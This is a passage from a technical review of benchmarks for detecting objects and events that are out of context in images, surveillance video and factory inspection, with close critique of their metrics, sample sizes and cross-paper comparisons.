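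The 100% figure measures only whether the drone could carry out the decision, which could still be wrong. The guarantee also depends on the slow model answering in time. The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds, but GPT-4 took about 19 seconds on average in the hardware measurements. A longer allowance would force a drone to slow down earlier, and a car on a fast road may have no safe way to wait that long. With the threshold that Sinha and colleagues used in their written scenarios, about 5% of normal observations also trigger the slow model. At the 20 checks a second their system can run, that would be about one false alarm a second if the alarms were spread evenly.

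### Checks against manipulated objects

Someone may also deliberately mislead a vision system by displaying a picture, projecting an image onto a road or editing the video. Consistency checks can catch some of these attempts. One kind compares data from different sensors, because a projected pedestrian appears in the camera image but has no solid body for a laser sensor to detect. Another compares successive frames, because a real pedestrian does not appear from nowhere or jump several metres between them. Elhafsi and colleagues cite earlier work that used both kinds to find perception errors.

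Neither would catch the stop sign on the billboard, because the sign stays in place from frame to frame and a laser sensor detects a solid, flat surface, much as it would for a real sign. To catch it, a detector has to judge the scene, for example by recognising that a stop sign does not belong partway along a motorway. Such checks can also help expose edited photographs. *Common Inpainted Objects In N Out of Context* (2026) adds context information to existing fake-image detectors without retraining them.

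A context check can only catch manipulations that break context. It would miss a false stop sign at a junction, or a speed limit changed from one common value to another, because both fit the scene. Context may even make such a forgery more convincing. A detector needs less visual evidence to accept an object in a likely place, so a much cruder imitation can succeed there than in an unlikely one.

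An attacker could also exploit the alarm. If a car brakes whenever something looks badly out of place, a harmless but absurd object beside the road may stop it. Comparing the image with a trusted map would help against both tricks, because a map can show whether a junction should have a stop sign. It would not help with temporary signs or pedestrians, which no map can list in advance.

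## Which photograph benchmarks test for ordinary things in the wrong context?

Six still-image benchmarks test whether a model can find ordinary things in the wrong context. Choi and colleagues assembled the oldest, MIT-OOC, from photographs, and Acharya and colleagues made COCO-OOC by pasting objects into images. Bozcan and Kayacan (2021) introduced AU-AIR-Anomaly, a set of drone images, in *Context-Dependent Anomaly Detection for Low Altitude Traffic Surveillance*. Vaska and Helus (2023) inpainted household scenes for *Evaluating the Capabilities of Multi-modal Reasoning Models with Synthetic Task Data*, and *Common Inpainted Objects In N Out of Context* presents COinCO, a larger set of inpainted images. The newest is CAAD, on which Mishra and colleagues tested CC-CLIP.

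| Collection | Where the anomalies come from | Images | What the model outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-OOC | collected photographs | 209 | which object is out of place |
| COCO-OOC | objects pasted into photographs | 106,036 | a score for each object |
| AU-AIR-Anomaly | drone images of traffic | 120 anomalous | whether an observation is abnormal for its place and time |
| Household scenes | objects inpainted into photographs | 10,527 | the name of the odd object |
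| COinCO | objects inpainted into photographs | 97,722 | whether a given object fits |
| CAAD | generated images for training, photographs for testing | 23,000 and 1,026 | a score for the whole image |

Other collections with misplaced objects, such as Bomatter and colleagues' rendered rooms, Li and colleagues' ORIC-Bench, and Lin and colleagues' OODBench, mainly test recognition. A model can correctly identify a train in an office without flagging it as out of place.

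### MIT-OOC

Choi and colleagues collected 209 photographs of objects out of context, such as a car in a swimming pool. They tested their model on the 161 photographs that had at least one misplaced object from a category the model covered. The model ranked a misplaced object first in 118 of these (73.3%).

Every photograph in the set contains an anomaly, so the test measures only whether a model can pick it out. A model that also reported anomalies in every ordinary scene would get the same score. When a camera records mostly ordinary scenes, detecting whether anything is wrong is at least as important as identifying which object is wrong.

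Judging some of the photographs requires more than knowing which objects go together and what they rest on. One shows a car squeezed between two buses, which the model classed as normal. In the same photograph, a truck seemed to rest on a car because the car partly hid it. These are good test cases, but there are few of them. Choi and colleagues put the images online in 2011 with their code, in a file of only 26 MB.

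### COCO-OOC

Acharya and colleagues built a much larger set by cutting objects out of COCO photographs along their outlines and pasting them into others. In 72,137 images, the pasted object is in the wrong kind of setting, and in the other 33,899 it is enlarged to between two and five times its original size. They also mention objects in the wrong location but give no separate count for these, and the first two groups already account for all 106,036 images.

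A simple rule counted animals, vehicles and street furniture as out of context indoors, and appliances, electronics and food as out of context outdoors. This works for an elephant in a living room, but the animals include cats and dogs, the vehicles include bicycles, the electronics include mobile phones, and the food includes sandwiches and apples. Few people would find a dog on a carpet, a phone in a street or a sandwich at a picnic strange.

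GCRN, which compares an object's appearance with what its neighbours suggest, was trained on ordinary COCO photographs. These presumably include plenty of dogs indoors, so GCRN should have given many of the doubtful cases low scores. Yet its AUROC on objects in the wrong setting was 0.986 with correct boxes and labels, compared with 0.921 on objects of the wrong size. The doubtful cases may be rare in the set, or GCRN may have partly responded to signs of pasting, since it also receives features computed from each object's pixels. The published scores are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

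COCO-OOC also directly measures how context affects recognition. Without its context network, GCRN correctly named 77% of normal objects and 69% of misplaced ones. With the context network, it correctly named 98% of normal objects but only 30% of misplaced ones. *Detecting Out-Of-Context Objects Using Graph Contextual Reasoning Network* (2022), the published version of the paper, presents these results as support for its hypothesis that fitting context helps recognition and unfitting context harms it. GCRN uses these errors to detect misplaced objects, but a robot relying on the same labels would misidentify most of those objects.

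The images have been public since April 2024, when the *COCO-OOC dataset* (2024) appeared as a 5.9 GB download.

### AU-AIR-Anomaly

Bozcan and Kayacan gave their detector a drone's GPS position and the time along with its pictures, whereas in the other five collections a model has to infer the context from the picture. The same traffic can then be normal at one place or hour and abnormal at another, even if the pictures look alike. Of the six collections, this one comes closest to the example of the museum at night, where the relevant facts are outside the image.

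Bozcan and Kayacan's detector, CADNet, uses a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress normal observations and rebuild them. It usually rebuilds unfamiliar observations less accurately, so the reconstruction error can serve as an anomaly score. A second network supplies the context, which lets the autoencoder learn what is normal for a place and time instead of what is normal overall. They tested CADNet on both point and contextual anomalies.

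Vaska and Helus count 120 anomalous samples in the set. A detector that caught half of 120 independent anomalies would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so only large differences between detectors would be convincing. All the samples show traffic from above, so they are of limited use for judging detectors on other scenes.

### Inpainted household scenes

In 2023, Vaska and Helus knew of no other collection of images for testing context-dependent anomalies than those 120 samples. They built their own almost automatically:

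1. They chose 80 cluttered photographs of eight kinds of indoor scene from Visual Genome, a large collection of labelled photographs, and marked three or four rectangles in each.
2. They chose 50 objects and decided by hand which would be odd in which scenes. They also sorted the objects and rectangles into three sizes: roughly that of an apple, a microwave or a large appliance.
3. For each rectangle and each odd object of the same size, Stable Diffusion, an image generator, drew the object in the rectangle ten times. The sizes had to match because the generator tended to stretch or shrink an object to fill the space.
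4. CLIP compared each drawing with descriptions of many kinds of object. A drawing passed if the intended object was among the five best matches and no human body part was. Stray arms and legs were a common sign of a failed drawing.

The pipeline produced 25,204 images in about eight hours on two graphics processors, and 10,527 of them (41.8%) passed. They include a chainsaw in a kitchen, an oyster in an office cubicle and a fire hydrant in a classroom. The rejected images included some good ones, but replacing them takes little computing time.

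The set's 10,527 images come from only 80 photographs, an average of about 130 images each, so the set is much less varied than its size suggests. A model that misreads one bathroom may get a hundred answers wrong for the same reason. A margin of error calculated as if all the images were independent would therefore be far too narrow.

Vaska and Helus tested BLIP-2, a vision-language model from early 2023. They defined a context-dependent anomaly in the prompt and asked which object in the scene was one. The larger of two versions gave the correct word 12.3% of the time. It scored 13.4% when a language model matched each answer to the nearest object class, so that "llama" could count as "alpaca". Even with only ten broad categories, such as tools and food, it scored 22.1%.

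A much simpler method, tested for comparison, divides a picture into regions and uses CLIP to measure how similar each region is to the others and to the whole picture. It names the object in the least similar region, and was right 38.0% of the time.

The 25-point gap probably exaggerates the advantage of comparing regions. The simple method always picked a region, whereas BLIP-2 had to interpret an unusual question and often named an ordinary object or described the room. Drawings that CLIP couldn't recognise had also been removed beforehand, which helps a method that uses CLIP to name objects.

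Flaws in the images may also have made the anomalies easier to find, as Vaska and Helus expect. Some inserted objects have the wrong pose or a background that doesn't match the room. A version that used only visual similarity scored 36.3%, while one that relied on written knowledge about the objects scored 12.2%. The gap could mean that many objects stood out because they looked different from the rest of the picture, or that the written descriptions were of little use.

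The BLIP-2 scores are now mainly of historical interest. Newer models have been tested on related benchmarks with different pictures: GPT-4 on MIT-OOC and COCO-OOC as part of Roy and colleagues' system, Qwen2-VL-2B on CAAD, and GPT-5 on ORIC-Bench. These benchmarks differ too much from the household test to predict a score on it, but GPT-5 found about 71% of the unexpected objects on ORIC-Bench, so a current model would probably score far above 13% on the household test.

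### COinCO

COinCO applies inpainting to nearly all of COCO. In each photograph, Stable Diffusion 2 replaces one randomly chosen object with an object from a randomly chosen class among COCO's 80. An object detector then checks whether the new object has appeared. If it hasn't, the inpainting is repeated up to twice, with the vision-language model Molmo as an additional checker, and the photograph is discarded if every attempt fails. This leaves 95,320 images for training and 2,402 for testing. Each comes from a different photograph, so COinCO has far more varied scenes than the household set.

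A random replacement can suit its scene, such as a cup on a kitchen table. The team therefore used Molmo to label each new object as in or out of context, based on its location, its size and the other objects present. Its labels matched people's in about 78% of the cases they checked. Inpainting succeeded more often with animals and food than with furniture, appliances and electronics, so the collection contains more cows and pizzas than random choice would produce.

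The team trained three small classifiers to judge whether an object belongs in its picture. The one that uses names receives the object's name and the average embedding of the other objects' names.

| What the classifier receives | Accuracy | Misplaced objects found |
|---|---|---|
| Image, with the object's position | 52.98% | 84.62% |
| Names of the objects | 76.33% | 73.02% |
| Both | 76.90% | 75.51% |

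Guessing would give 50%, so the image alone is almost useless here. Adding it to the names gains 0.57 points, which could easily be chance in a test of a few thousand examples. The team concludes that judging context depends mainly on reasoning. That may be true, but the way they built the test also strongly favors names.

Much of the advantage comes from choosing the new objects at random. A giraffe will often end up among sinks and toilets, and the mismatch is clear from the objects' names alone. A floating cup or a dog as big as a car can't be detected from names, but random replacement probably produces fewer errors of that kind than mismatched objects.

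The object's name alone may help a classifier guess the label, even without any context. To get equal numbers of the two labels, the team added unaltered objects from COCO and assumed that they were in context. Their classes are as common as they are in everyday photographs, whereas the replacements come from 80 classes in roughly equal numbers. If 30% of the in-context objects were people, compared with 1 in 80 of the out-of-context ones, a rule that labels every person in context and everything else out of context would be right 64% of the time without using the scene. Testing a classifier that receives only the object's name would show how much of the 76% comes from such differences.

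The image classifier was also at a disadvantage because it used the encoder from Stable Diffusion, which compresses pictures so that the generator can rebuild them and was not trained to recognise objects. An encoder such as CLIP's might have added much more information to the names. The Stable Diffusion encoder did better on another task, in which a model guessed what a region had contained before inpainting. The model's first five guesses included the right class 42.8% of the time, compared with 7.3% for a method that counts which objects usually appear together. Part of this lead may come from learning which objects are common, but the encoder evidently preserves some useful information.

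A stronger image classifier could also succeed by learning to detect inpainting instead of judging context, because every out-of-context object in the test is inpainted while many of the in-context objects are untouched. Inpainting does leave detectable traces in COinCO, where CAT-Net, a detector of edited images, located the inpainted pixels with an AUROC of 97.4%. A fairer test would use only inpainted objects and compare those that fit their scenes with those that don't.

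### CAAD

Mishra and colleagues avoid this problem by testing on photographs without inserted objects. Their training set, CAAD-Syn, contains 23,000 generated images of 15 subjects, such as boats, sofas and people running. FLUX.2, an image generator, made them from human-written prompts that placed each subject in several normal and several abnormal settings. Every setting appears in both normal and abnormal images, so a detector can't succeed by labeling every highway scene abnormal.

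People then spent one to two minutes inspecting each image and removed about a fifth, mostly for faults such as wrong perspective or lighting. At that rate, the inspection took roughly 480 to 960 hours. This was much more work than the household set's automatic filter required, and it gives more reason to trust the individual images.

CAAD-Real, the test part, has 547 normal and 479 anomalous photographs of the same subjects. Mishra and colleagues searched the free photography sites Pexels and Unsplash exhaustively and describe 479 anomalous photographs as a practical upper limit. Each detector gives every photograph a single score and doesn't have to locate the odd object. The researchers retrained the CLIP-based detectors on CAAD-Syn but used the two vision-language models, Qwen2-VL-2B and InternVL-1B, without retraining.

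| Detector | Type | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-CLIP | CLIP with separate branches | 80.2% | 81.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | vision-language model | 73.1% | 71.2% |
| AA-CLIP | CLIP-based | 61.5% | 65.6% |
| CRTNet | context-based recogniser | 61.4% | 64.3% |
| AnomalyCLIP | CLIP-based | 60.1% | 61.8% |
| PromptAD | CLIP-based | 59.6% | 60.2% |
| WinCLIP | CLIP-based | 55.2% | 57.4% |
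| AdaCLIP | CLIP-based | 54.3% | 56.3% |
| IIPAD | CLIP-based | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| InternVL-1B | vision-language model | 44.5% | 50.2% |
| CLIP | unmodified | 41.2% | 45.2% |

The six adapted CLIP detectors were designed to find defects such as scratches, and none scores above 62% here. AA-CLIP reaches 92.0% on photographs of faulty products, so a detector that scores well on defects evidently won't necessarily score well on objects in the wrong context.

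With this many photographs, an AUROC of 75% or 80% has a margin of error of about 3 points, so CC-CLIP's 7-point lead over Qwen2-VL-2B is unlikely to be due to chance. Mishra and colleagues also report that CC-CLIP beats every other detector after training on only four normal and four anomalous images per subject, but its score of 74.2% is then only 1.1 points above Qwen2-VL-2B's, which is within the margin of error.

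Differences between subjects are also less certain than the published error ranges suggest. CC-CLIP scores 96.2% on shopping carts and 70.5% on runners. The error ranges, 0.4 to 1.6 points depending on the subject, cover only the variation between three training runs. Each subject has about 32 anomalous photographs on average, so an AUROC near 75% for one subject would have a margin of error of about 12 points. Shopping carts are very probably easier than runners, but the order of the seven subjects that score between 70% and 75% is unreliable.

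Mishra and colleagues degraded the test photographs to check whether CC-CLIP relies on fine pixel patterns. The model's AUROC hardly changed with heavy JPEG compression (80.1%) or added noise (79.4%), and heavy blur reduced it only to 77.4%. This is good evidence that the model doesn't depend on fine detail, but it could still be using broader differences in style, which survive compression and blur. For example, someone who photographs a sofa in a field has probably staged the picture, and may frame and light it differently from a picture of a sofa in a living room.

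The comparison with vision-language models is the least informative part of the results, because both models are small. Qwen2-VL-2B, from 2024, has about two billion parameters, and InternVL-1B has about one billion. Mishra and colleagues tested no frontier model. They also claim that CC-CLIP beats these models despite being "orders of magnitude smaller", but they report that it has 462 million parameters, about a quarter as many as Qwen2-VL-2B and half as many as InternVL-1B.

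The procedure may also have lowered the models' scores. Mishra and colleagues asked each model to rate how normal a scene was from 0 to 10 and to reply with only a number. The models therefore could not reason in writing, and whole-number ratings would give many photographs the same score. When the researchers instead asked how typical or expected the scene was, Qwen2-VL-2B fell 4 points to 69.5% and InternVL-1B rose 8 points to 52.2%. This small change in wording shifted the scores by about as much as the gap between CC-CLIP and Qwen2-VL-2B.

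CC-CLIP also received the name of each photograph's subject and had trained on 23,000 images of the same subjects. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't strictly controlled and that the vision-language models may have seen some of the test photographs during training, since the photographs come from the web. Testing current models on the same 1,026 photographs would be easy and much more informative.

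### Do the comparisons across papers hold?

Mishra and colleagues also tested CC-CLIP, without further training, on the two older out-of-context collections. They compared its accuracy with published figures and concluded that it was more accurate "by a clear margin".

| System | MIT-OOC | COCO-OOC |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 73.29% | not tested |
| GCRN | not tested | 84.85% |
| Roy and colleagues | 90.82% | 87.26% |
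| CC-CLIP | 95.24% | 97.20% |

Results in the same column of the table come from papers that measured different things. The 73.29% is the share of photographs (118 of 161) in which Choi and colleagues' model ranked a misplaced object first. CC-CLIP gave each image a single score, which counted as an alarm above 0.5, and was tested on a version of MIT-OOC with only 42 test images. It didn't have to identify the misplaced object, but it also didn't receive the labels and outlines that Choi and colleagues' model used.

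Mishra and colleagues don't say whether the 42 images include any normal ones. Choi and colleagues' collection consists entirely of out-of-context photographs. If all 42 images come from that collection, the accuracy is the share of anomalies detected, and a program that flagged every image would score 100%.

Even if the images were a fair mixture, 42 would be too few to support a clear win. An accuracy of 95.24% means 40 correct out of 42. If a detector has a true accuracy of p, its chance of getting at least 40 right is

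P(at least 40) = 861 p⁴⁰(1 − p)² + 42 p⁴¹(1 − p) + p⁴²

where 861 is the number of ways to choose the two images it gets wrong. This chance is 2.5% when p is about 83.8%. At the other end, a detector with a true accuracy of about 99.4% has a 2.5% chance of getting 40 or fewer right. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 84% to 99%, and the rival's 90.82% is well inside it. On 42 images, a gap of 4.4 points amounts to about two images.

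Roy and colleagues' score of 90.82% can't be the share of 42 images judged correctly, because 38 correct would give 90.48% and 39 would give 92.86%. It doesn't fit 161 or 209 images either. The smallest test that could produce it has 98 cases, with 89 correct. Roy and colleagues aimed to locate misplaced objects as well as flag images, so they may have counted objects instead of images, or averaged several results. Either way, their score and CC-CLIP's are not two results on the same 42 images.

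The COCO-OOC column has similar problems. Acharya and colleagues used AUROC to evaluate how well GCRN detects misplaced objects, and neither version of their paper gives an accuracy of 84.85%. They describe 106,036 altered images and trained on ordinary COCO photographs, whereas Mishra and colleagues list about 30,000 training images and 2,400 test images. Chance wouldn't explain a 10-point lead over Roy and colleagues on 2,400 images, but a different selection of images or a different task might.

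It is also odd that CC-CLIP does so much better on the older collections than on CAAD-Real. Its AUROC of 80.2% on CAAD-Real would correspond to an accuracy of about 73% at the best threshold on a balanced test, if the scores of normal and anomalous photographs followed bell curves of equal width. Its results of 95% and 97% on the older collections suggest that those images are much easier, or that few of them are normal.

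Mishra and colleagues describe the older collections as full of physical or spatial implausibility that low-level visual cues can often reveal. This description fits COCO-OOC poorly, since 68% of its images show an object in the wrong kind of setting. If it did fit, high scores on COCO-OOC would be weak evidence that CC-CLIP uses context. Pasted objects could affect the scores even though CC-CLIP never trained on pasted images and so could not have learned that their edges signal an anomaly. A crude paste may still look strange enough to match the phrase "unusual place" better than "normal place", regardless of what the object is or where it is placed.

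## How is context tested in video, on production lines and on roads?

A photograph from the web doesn't come with a record of what is usual in the place it shows, so still-image benchmarks mostly use things that would look odd to anyone, such as a sofa in a field. A surveillance camera films the same place for months, and a factory camera photographs the same product thousands of times. Researchers can record what is normal in these settings and also test for events that break only a local rule.

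### Allowed in one place and banned in another

*A New Comprehensive Benchmark for Semi-supervised Video Anomaly Detection and Anticipation* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced NWPU Campus, a dataset of 16.3 hours of video from 43 outdoor locations on a university campus. The 305 training videos show only normal events, while the 242 test videos include 28 kinds of anomaly. Some, such as stealing, are abnormal anywhere, but others depend on the scene. Cycling is normal on a road but not on a footpath, and a left turn is abnormal only where left turns are prohibited.

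Cameras rarely record anomalies, so volunteers acted out most of them. A detector might then learn to recognise the volunteers instead of the anomalies, so the volunteers also performed harmless versions of the same events, such as walking up to a fence and leaving without climbing it.

The best-known video benchmark for scene-dependent anomalies has no separate score for them. Annotators marked every test frame as normal or abnormal but did not record the kind of event it shows. The usual score, AUROC over frames, therefore combines scene-dependent anomalies, such as cyclists on footpaths, with others, such as thefts.

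An experiment in the same paper suggests how much the scene matters. The detector predicts each frame from the previous ones and uses the prediction error as its anomaly score. Giving it an image of the background raised AUROC on NWPU Campus from 65.8% to 68.2%. The researchers also rearranged part of ShanghaiTech, an older campus dataset, to make cycling a scene-dependent anomaly across four scenes. There, the background image raised AUROC from 70.4% to 82.7%. The much larger gain suggests that most of NWPU Campus's difficulty does not come from scene dependence, although the rearranged set is also simpler.

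Scores on NWPU Campus have since risen. *A Unified Score Matching Paradigm for Video Anomaly Detection and Anticipation* (Cao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports 76.9% for a detector that receives the camera's identity. The paper does not report a test of the detector on NWPU Campus without that information, but it does make the comparison for a related task, predicting whether an anomaly is about to happen. Adding the camera's identity raised AUROC on that task only from 68.1% to 68.6%, so better use of context may explain little of the recent progress. People still do much better at the prediction task, scoring 90.4% for anomalies in the next three seconds compared with the detector's 69.1%.

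Results also depend on how AUROC is averaged. Micro AUROC pools the frames from all test videos, while macro AUROC scores each video separately and averages the results. Cao, Liang and colleagues prefer macro AUROC, but it can hide the error that a test of scene dependence should detect.

Suppose a detector gives every frame with a cyclist a score of 1 and every other frame a score of 0. It is tested on two videos of 1,000 frames each. One shows a footpath where cyclists are banned but appear in 100 frames, and the other shows a road where they are allowed and appear in 500. The detector's AUROC on the footpath video is 100%. The road video has no anomalies, so its AUROC is undefined and macro AUROC is also 100%, even though the detector's scores don't depend on the scene. When the frames are pooled, each anomalous frame scores higher than 1,400 of the 1,900 normal frames and ties with the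 other 500, so micro AUROC is 86.8%.

Micro AUROC also has a weakness, as Wilkinghoff and colleagues point out, because it assumes one consistent ranking across all contexts. A detector can rank frames correctly for each camera and still get a lower micro AUROC because its scores run higher on one camera than on another. An operator could fix that by setting a separate threshold for each camera. Reporting both averages makes sense, but a high macro score alone is weak evidence that a detector takes the scene into account.

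Scoring the scene-dependent events separately would also help. *Beyond Isolated Entities* (2026) shows that the test set can be divided by hand, although it evaluates only on a subset of scene-independent anomalies, such as climbing and fighting.

### One street over two summers

Ramachandra and Jones (2019), in *Street Scene*, argue that a detector should learn from one camera at a time, because footage of other places cannot show that people never walk on a particular patch of grass. Their dataset comes from a single camera looking down on a two-lane street with bicycle lanes and pavements. It has 203,257 frames at 15 frames per second, or about 3.8 hours, all recorded in daylight.

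They first wrote down what counts as normal. For example, cyclists ride in the correct direction in a bicycle lane, or turn into or out of one. They then chose training videos that meet these conditions. The test videos contain 205 unstaged events of 17 types that break them. Jaywalking (61), cycling outside the lane (42) and loitering (36) make up about two-thirds of the events, while five types occur only once or twice. The results are therefore much stronger evidence of how well a method detects jaywalking than of how well it detects rarer events, such as motorcycles on the pavement.

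Annotators drew a box around each anomaly in every frame, so a detector can be scored on whether it found the right thing. With frame-level scoring, a detector gets credit for any alarm in an anomalous frame. Ramachandra and Jones show a frame that counts as a success even though the detector flagged something other than the person opening a car boot.

They propose two replacements:

- The region score is the share of anomalous boxes that the detector finds. A flagged region matches a box if the area they share is at least 10% of the area they cover together.
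- The track score is the share of whole events found. An event counts if the detector finds at least 10% of its boxes.

A jaywalker who takes ten seconds to cross produces one track and 150 boxes, and the detector must find 15 of those boxes to get credit for the track. Long events dominate the region score because they produce many more boxes: someone who loiters for two minutes produces 1,800.

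Both scores are averages over false-alarm rates from zero to one false region per frame. At 15 frames per second, the upper limit is 900 false regions a minute, far more than any operator would accept. *Advancing Video Anomaly Detection* (2025) adds that the 10% thresholds are lenient and that few research groups report these scores. The scores are still more informative than frame-level AUROC because they require the detector to flag roughly the right place.

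*Detecting Contextual Anomalies by Discovering Consistent Spatial Regions* (Yang and Radke, 2025) shows why many video detectors miss this kind of anomaly. Yang and Radke trained a convolutional autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images, on pictures with red squares only at the upper left and blue circles only in the lower half. The network then rebuilt both shapes perfectly wherever they appeared. Such networks process every part of an image in the same way, so a shape in the wrong place causes no extra error.

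Their own detector learns a map of the street from how objects move through it. For each pixel, it records which kinds of object pass, in which direction and how fast, then groups similar pixels into 12 regions, such as a traffic lane or a pavement. Each region has its own statistical model of normal activity. When a jaywalker steps from the bicycle lane into the traffic lane, the anomaly score rises sharply.

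| Detector and dataset | Region score | Track score | Frame AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion baseline (2019), Street Scene | 11.0% | 52.0% | 51.0% |
| Foreground baseline (2019), Street Scene | 21.0% | 53.0% | 61.0% |
| T-EVAL (2024), Street Scene | 30.9% | 72.9% | not given |
| Yang and Radke, Street Scene | 34.0% | 62.5% | 67.0% |
| Yang and Radke, UCSD Ped2 | 84.8% | 99.1% | 99.0% |

Most anomalies in the older UCSD Ped2 dataset are objects such as bicycles and carts on a walkway. A detector can find them from a single frame without considering where they are. One method scores 99% on Ped2 but 67% on Street Scene, so a near-perfect score on Ped2 is weak evidence that a detector can apply local rules.

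The map also needs to come from behaviour. When Yang and Radke replaced their regions with ones from a model that labels surfaces by appearance, the region score dropped from 34.0% to 20.5%. Two lanes of traffic look alike even though cars should travel along them in opposite directions. Removing speed from the map made only the track score worse. The region score was slightly higher (35.6%) and frame AUROC was clearly higher (73.1%), so the results don't quite support the researchers' claim that object type, direction and speed are all needed for the best performance.

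### Telling a model the local rules

A vision-language model doesn't need weeks of footage from a street to detect anomalies there if it is given the rules. *ESOM* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces OpenDef-Bench to test this. The benchmark pairs each of 770 surveillance videos (27.7 hours in total) with one or more lists of events that count as abnormal. For example, a pet entering a meeting room is an anomaly under one list and normal under another. A detector that ignores the list gives the pet the same score both times, so it can't do well on such pairs.

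Liu, Wu and colleagues limited changes in what counted as abnormal mostly to minor matters such as smoking. An earlier test had also varied whether explosions and car accidents counted as abnormal, which no real operator would do.

The table compares results on OpenDef-Bench with results on UCF-Crime, a collection of internet videos with a fixed list of anomalies. ESOM, the researchers' own system, runs on Qwen3-VL-8B, the model in the row above it. ESOM also rewrites the rules more precisely, keeps a memory of earlier footage and turns the model's answers into a score for each frame.

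| System | AUROC, changing rules | Correct event chosen, changing rules | AUROC, UCF-Crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaGoVAD | 48.2% | 9.3% | 81.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, streaming | 52.7% | 27.4% | 72.0% |
| ESOM | 59.2% | 32.7% | 86.2% |

Even the best system is only 9 points above guessing when the rules change. Yang and Radke argue that language models succeed at video anomaly detection largely because the benchmarks' anomalies match common sense, which is a likely reason for the contrast. A model that already associates fighting with trouble needs no local rule to flag a fight. The videos in the two collections also differ in other ways, so the rules may not account for the whole gap.

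The low scores may also reflect trouble seeing and timing events more than trouble applying rules. Some lists require a model to distinguish riding a bicycle with one hand from cycling with a passenger, and AUROC depends on flagging the right frames. Qwen3-VL-8B is a small model, and the researchers tested no frontier model on OpenDef-Bench. The results are good evidence that stating the rules is not enough for small models, but they are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

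OpenDef-Bench also makes context easier to use than it would be in practice, because it supplies the context as a list of events. *Cerberus* (2025) presents a system that generates its own rules for a scene. A vision-language model describes what people and vehicles do in normal footage, and a language model condenses the descriptions into rules. The rules can be incomplete, so the system also compares new footage with altered descriptions of normal actions.

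Descriptions can also help an existing detector. *Leveraging Multimodal LLM Descriptions of Activity for Explainable Semi-Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2025) tested this on ComplexVAD, a street dataset whose anomalies involve interactions between objects. Adding descriptions raised the region score from 19% to 25% and the track score from 64% to 70%, though most anomalous regions still went undetected.

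### Sound parts in the wrong arrangement

On a production line, the context is the design of the product. Most factory benchmarks contain structural anomalies, such as scratches and dents, which change how part of the product looks. *Beyond Dents and Scratches* (Bergmann, Batzner and colleagues, 2022) introduced MVTec LOCO AD to test for logical anomalies as well, in which every part may be sound but the number, position or combination of parts is wrong. The dataset has 3,644 images of five products: breakfast boxes, juice bottles, boxes of pushpins, bags of screws and cable connectors.

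In a normal box of pushpins, every compartment holds one pin. Suppose one compartment has two pins and another is empty. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) notes that general detectors such as PatchCore struggle with this kind of fault because they model what is normal locally. PatchCore compares small patches of an image with patches from normal images. Each pin looks like a normal pin, and the floor of the empty compartment looks like the floor around any pin, so PatchCore may find nothing unusual. The total number of pins is also correct, so a detector has to check how many are in each compartment.

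Scoring the location of such a fault is awkward. Either of the two pins could be the extra one, and a missing pin could have been anywhere in its compartment. The benchmark's metric, saturated per-region overlap (sPRO), allows for this. Annotators mark the whole area where the fault could be, and assign a smaller area that is enough for full credit:

sPRO = (1/m) Σ min(|A_i ∩ P| / s_i, 1)

Here m is the number of faults, A_i is the marked area for fault i, P is the set of pixels the detector flags, and s_i is the area needed for full credit.

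In this example with invented sizes, each pin covers 400 pixels and each compartment covers 5,000. The detector flags one of the two pins completely and 100 pixels of the empty compartment.

| Fault | Marked area | Area for full credit | Area flagged | Ordinary overlap | Saturated overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pins in one compartment | 800 | 400 | 400 | 50% | 100% |
| Missing pin | 5,000 | 400 | 100 | 2% | 25% |
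| Average | | | | 26% | 62.5% |

An ordinary overlap measure would penalise a detector for flagging only one of the two pins, although removing either would correct the compartment. The metric measures sPRO at a range of low false-positive rates, so a detector that flags the whole image does not score well.

Scores for detecting surface defects are close to the maximum on the older benchmarks. *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (2026) reports an AUROC of 99.1% for both its own method and PatchCore on MVTec AD, which covers 15 products and contains mostly structural anomalies. Comparing this figure directly with scores for logical anomalies on MVTec LOCO AD would be misleading, because that dataset is harder even for surface defects. Among the ten methods compared in *Template-Based Feature Aggregation Network for Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2026),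 including PatchCore, the best AUROC for structural anomalies on MVTec LOCO AD was 85.4%.

It is fairer to compare performance on logical and structural anomalies within the same dataset, where specialised detectors have nearly closed the gap. Fučka and colleagues reported in 2025 that their detector, SALAD, reached 96.1%. If that is the mean of the logical and structural scores, as is usual for this benchmark, both are at least 92.2%. SALAD adds a branch that examines how the parts are composed. Another method, CSAD, divides the image into components and compares their distribution with that in normal images.

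This knowledge of composition is narrow. The calibrated-fusion detector scored 99.1% on MVTec AD with its logical branches switched off and 78.4% with them on. Rules that suit a box of pushpins can produce false alarms on products they don't apply to, so somebody has to decide which checks each product needs. The detectors may also depend on tidy photographs. *EviRef* (2026) describes a newer dataset, VID-AD, which shows the same scenes with different backgrounds, lighting and image quality. A detector must ignore these covariate shifts and still notice a broken rule.

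Small differences in scores on individual products should be treated with caution. For breakfast boxes, *Hypergraph Normal World Models for Logical Visual Anomaly Detection* (2026) lists 102 normal test images and 83 logical anomalies. An AUROC of 90% on that many images has a margin of error of about 5 points.

### Objects compared with their neighbours

When nobody has specified what is normal, a detector can sometimes compare several copies of the same thing within a scene. If nine mugs on a table have handles and a tenth does not, the tenth is probably broken. The lack of a handle would be normal on a table of ten tumblers. *Odd-One-Out* (Bhunia, Li and Bilen, 2025) defines a task in which a detector must find the odd-looking objects in a scene by comparing them with the others.

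Objects can hide parts of one another, so the detector receives several views of the scene. It builds a 3D representation of each object, then compares the objects part by part. The researchers made two benchmarks for the task, ToysAD-8K (toys) and PartsAD-15K (mechanical parts).

This approach does use context, because the same mug can be normal on one table and anomalous on another. It also removes the need for training images of each normal product. But it relies on most of the objects being free of defects. If a machine damages every part in a batch in the same way, no part will differ from the rest. The approach also wouldn't help much with the runner on the highway, who has no other runners nearby for comparison and would look normal beside them if there were any.

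### Known objects in unusual places on the road

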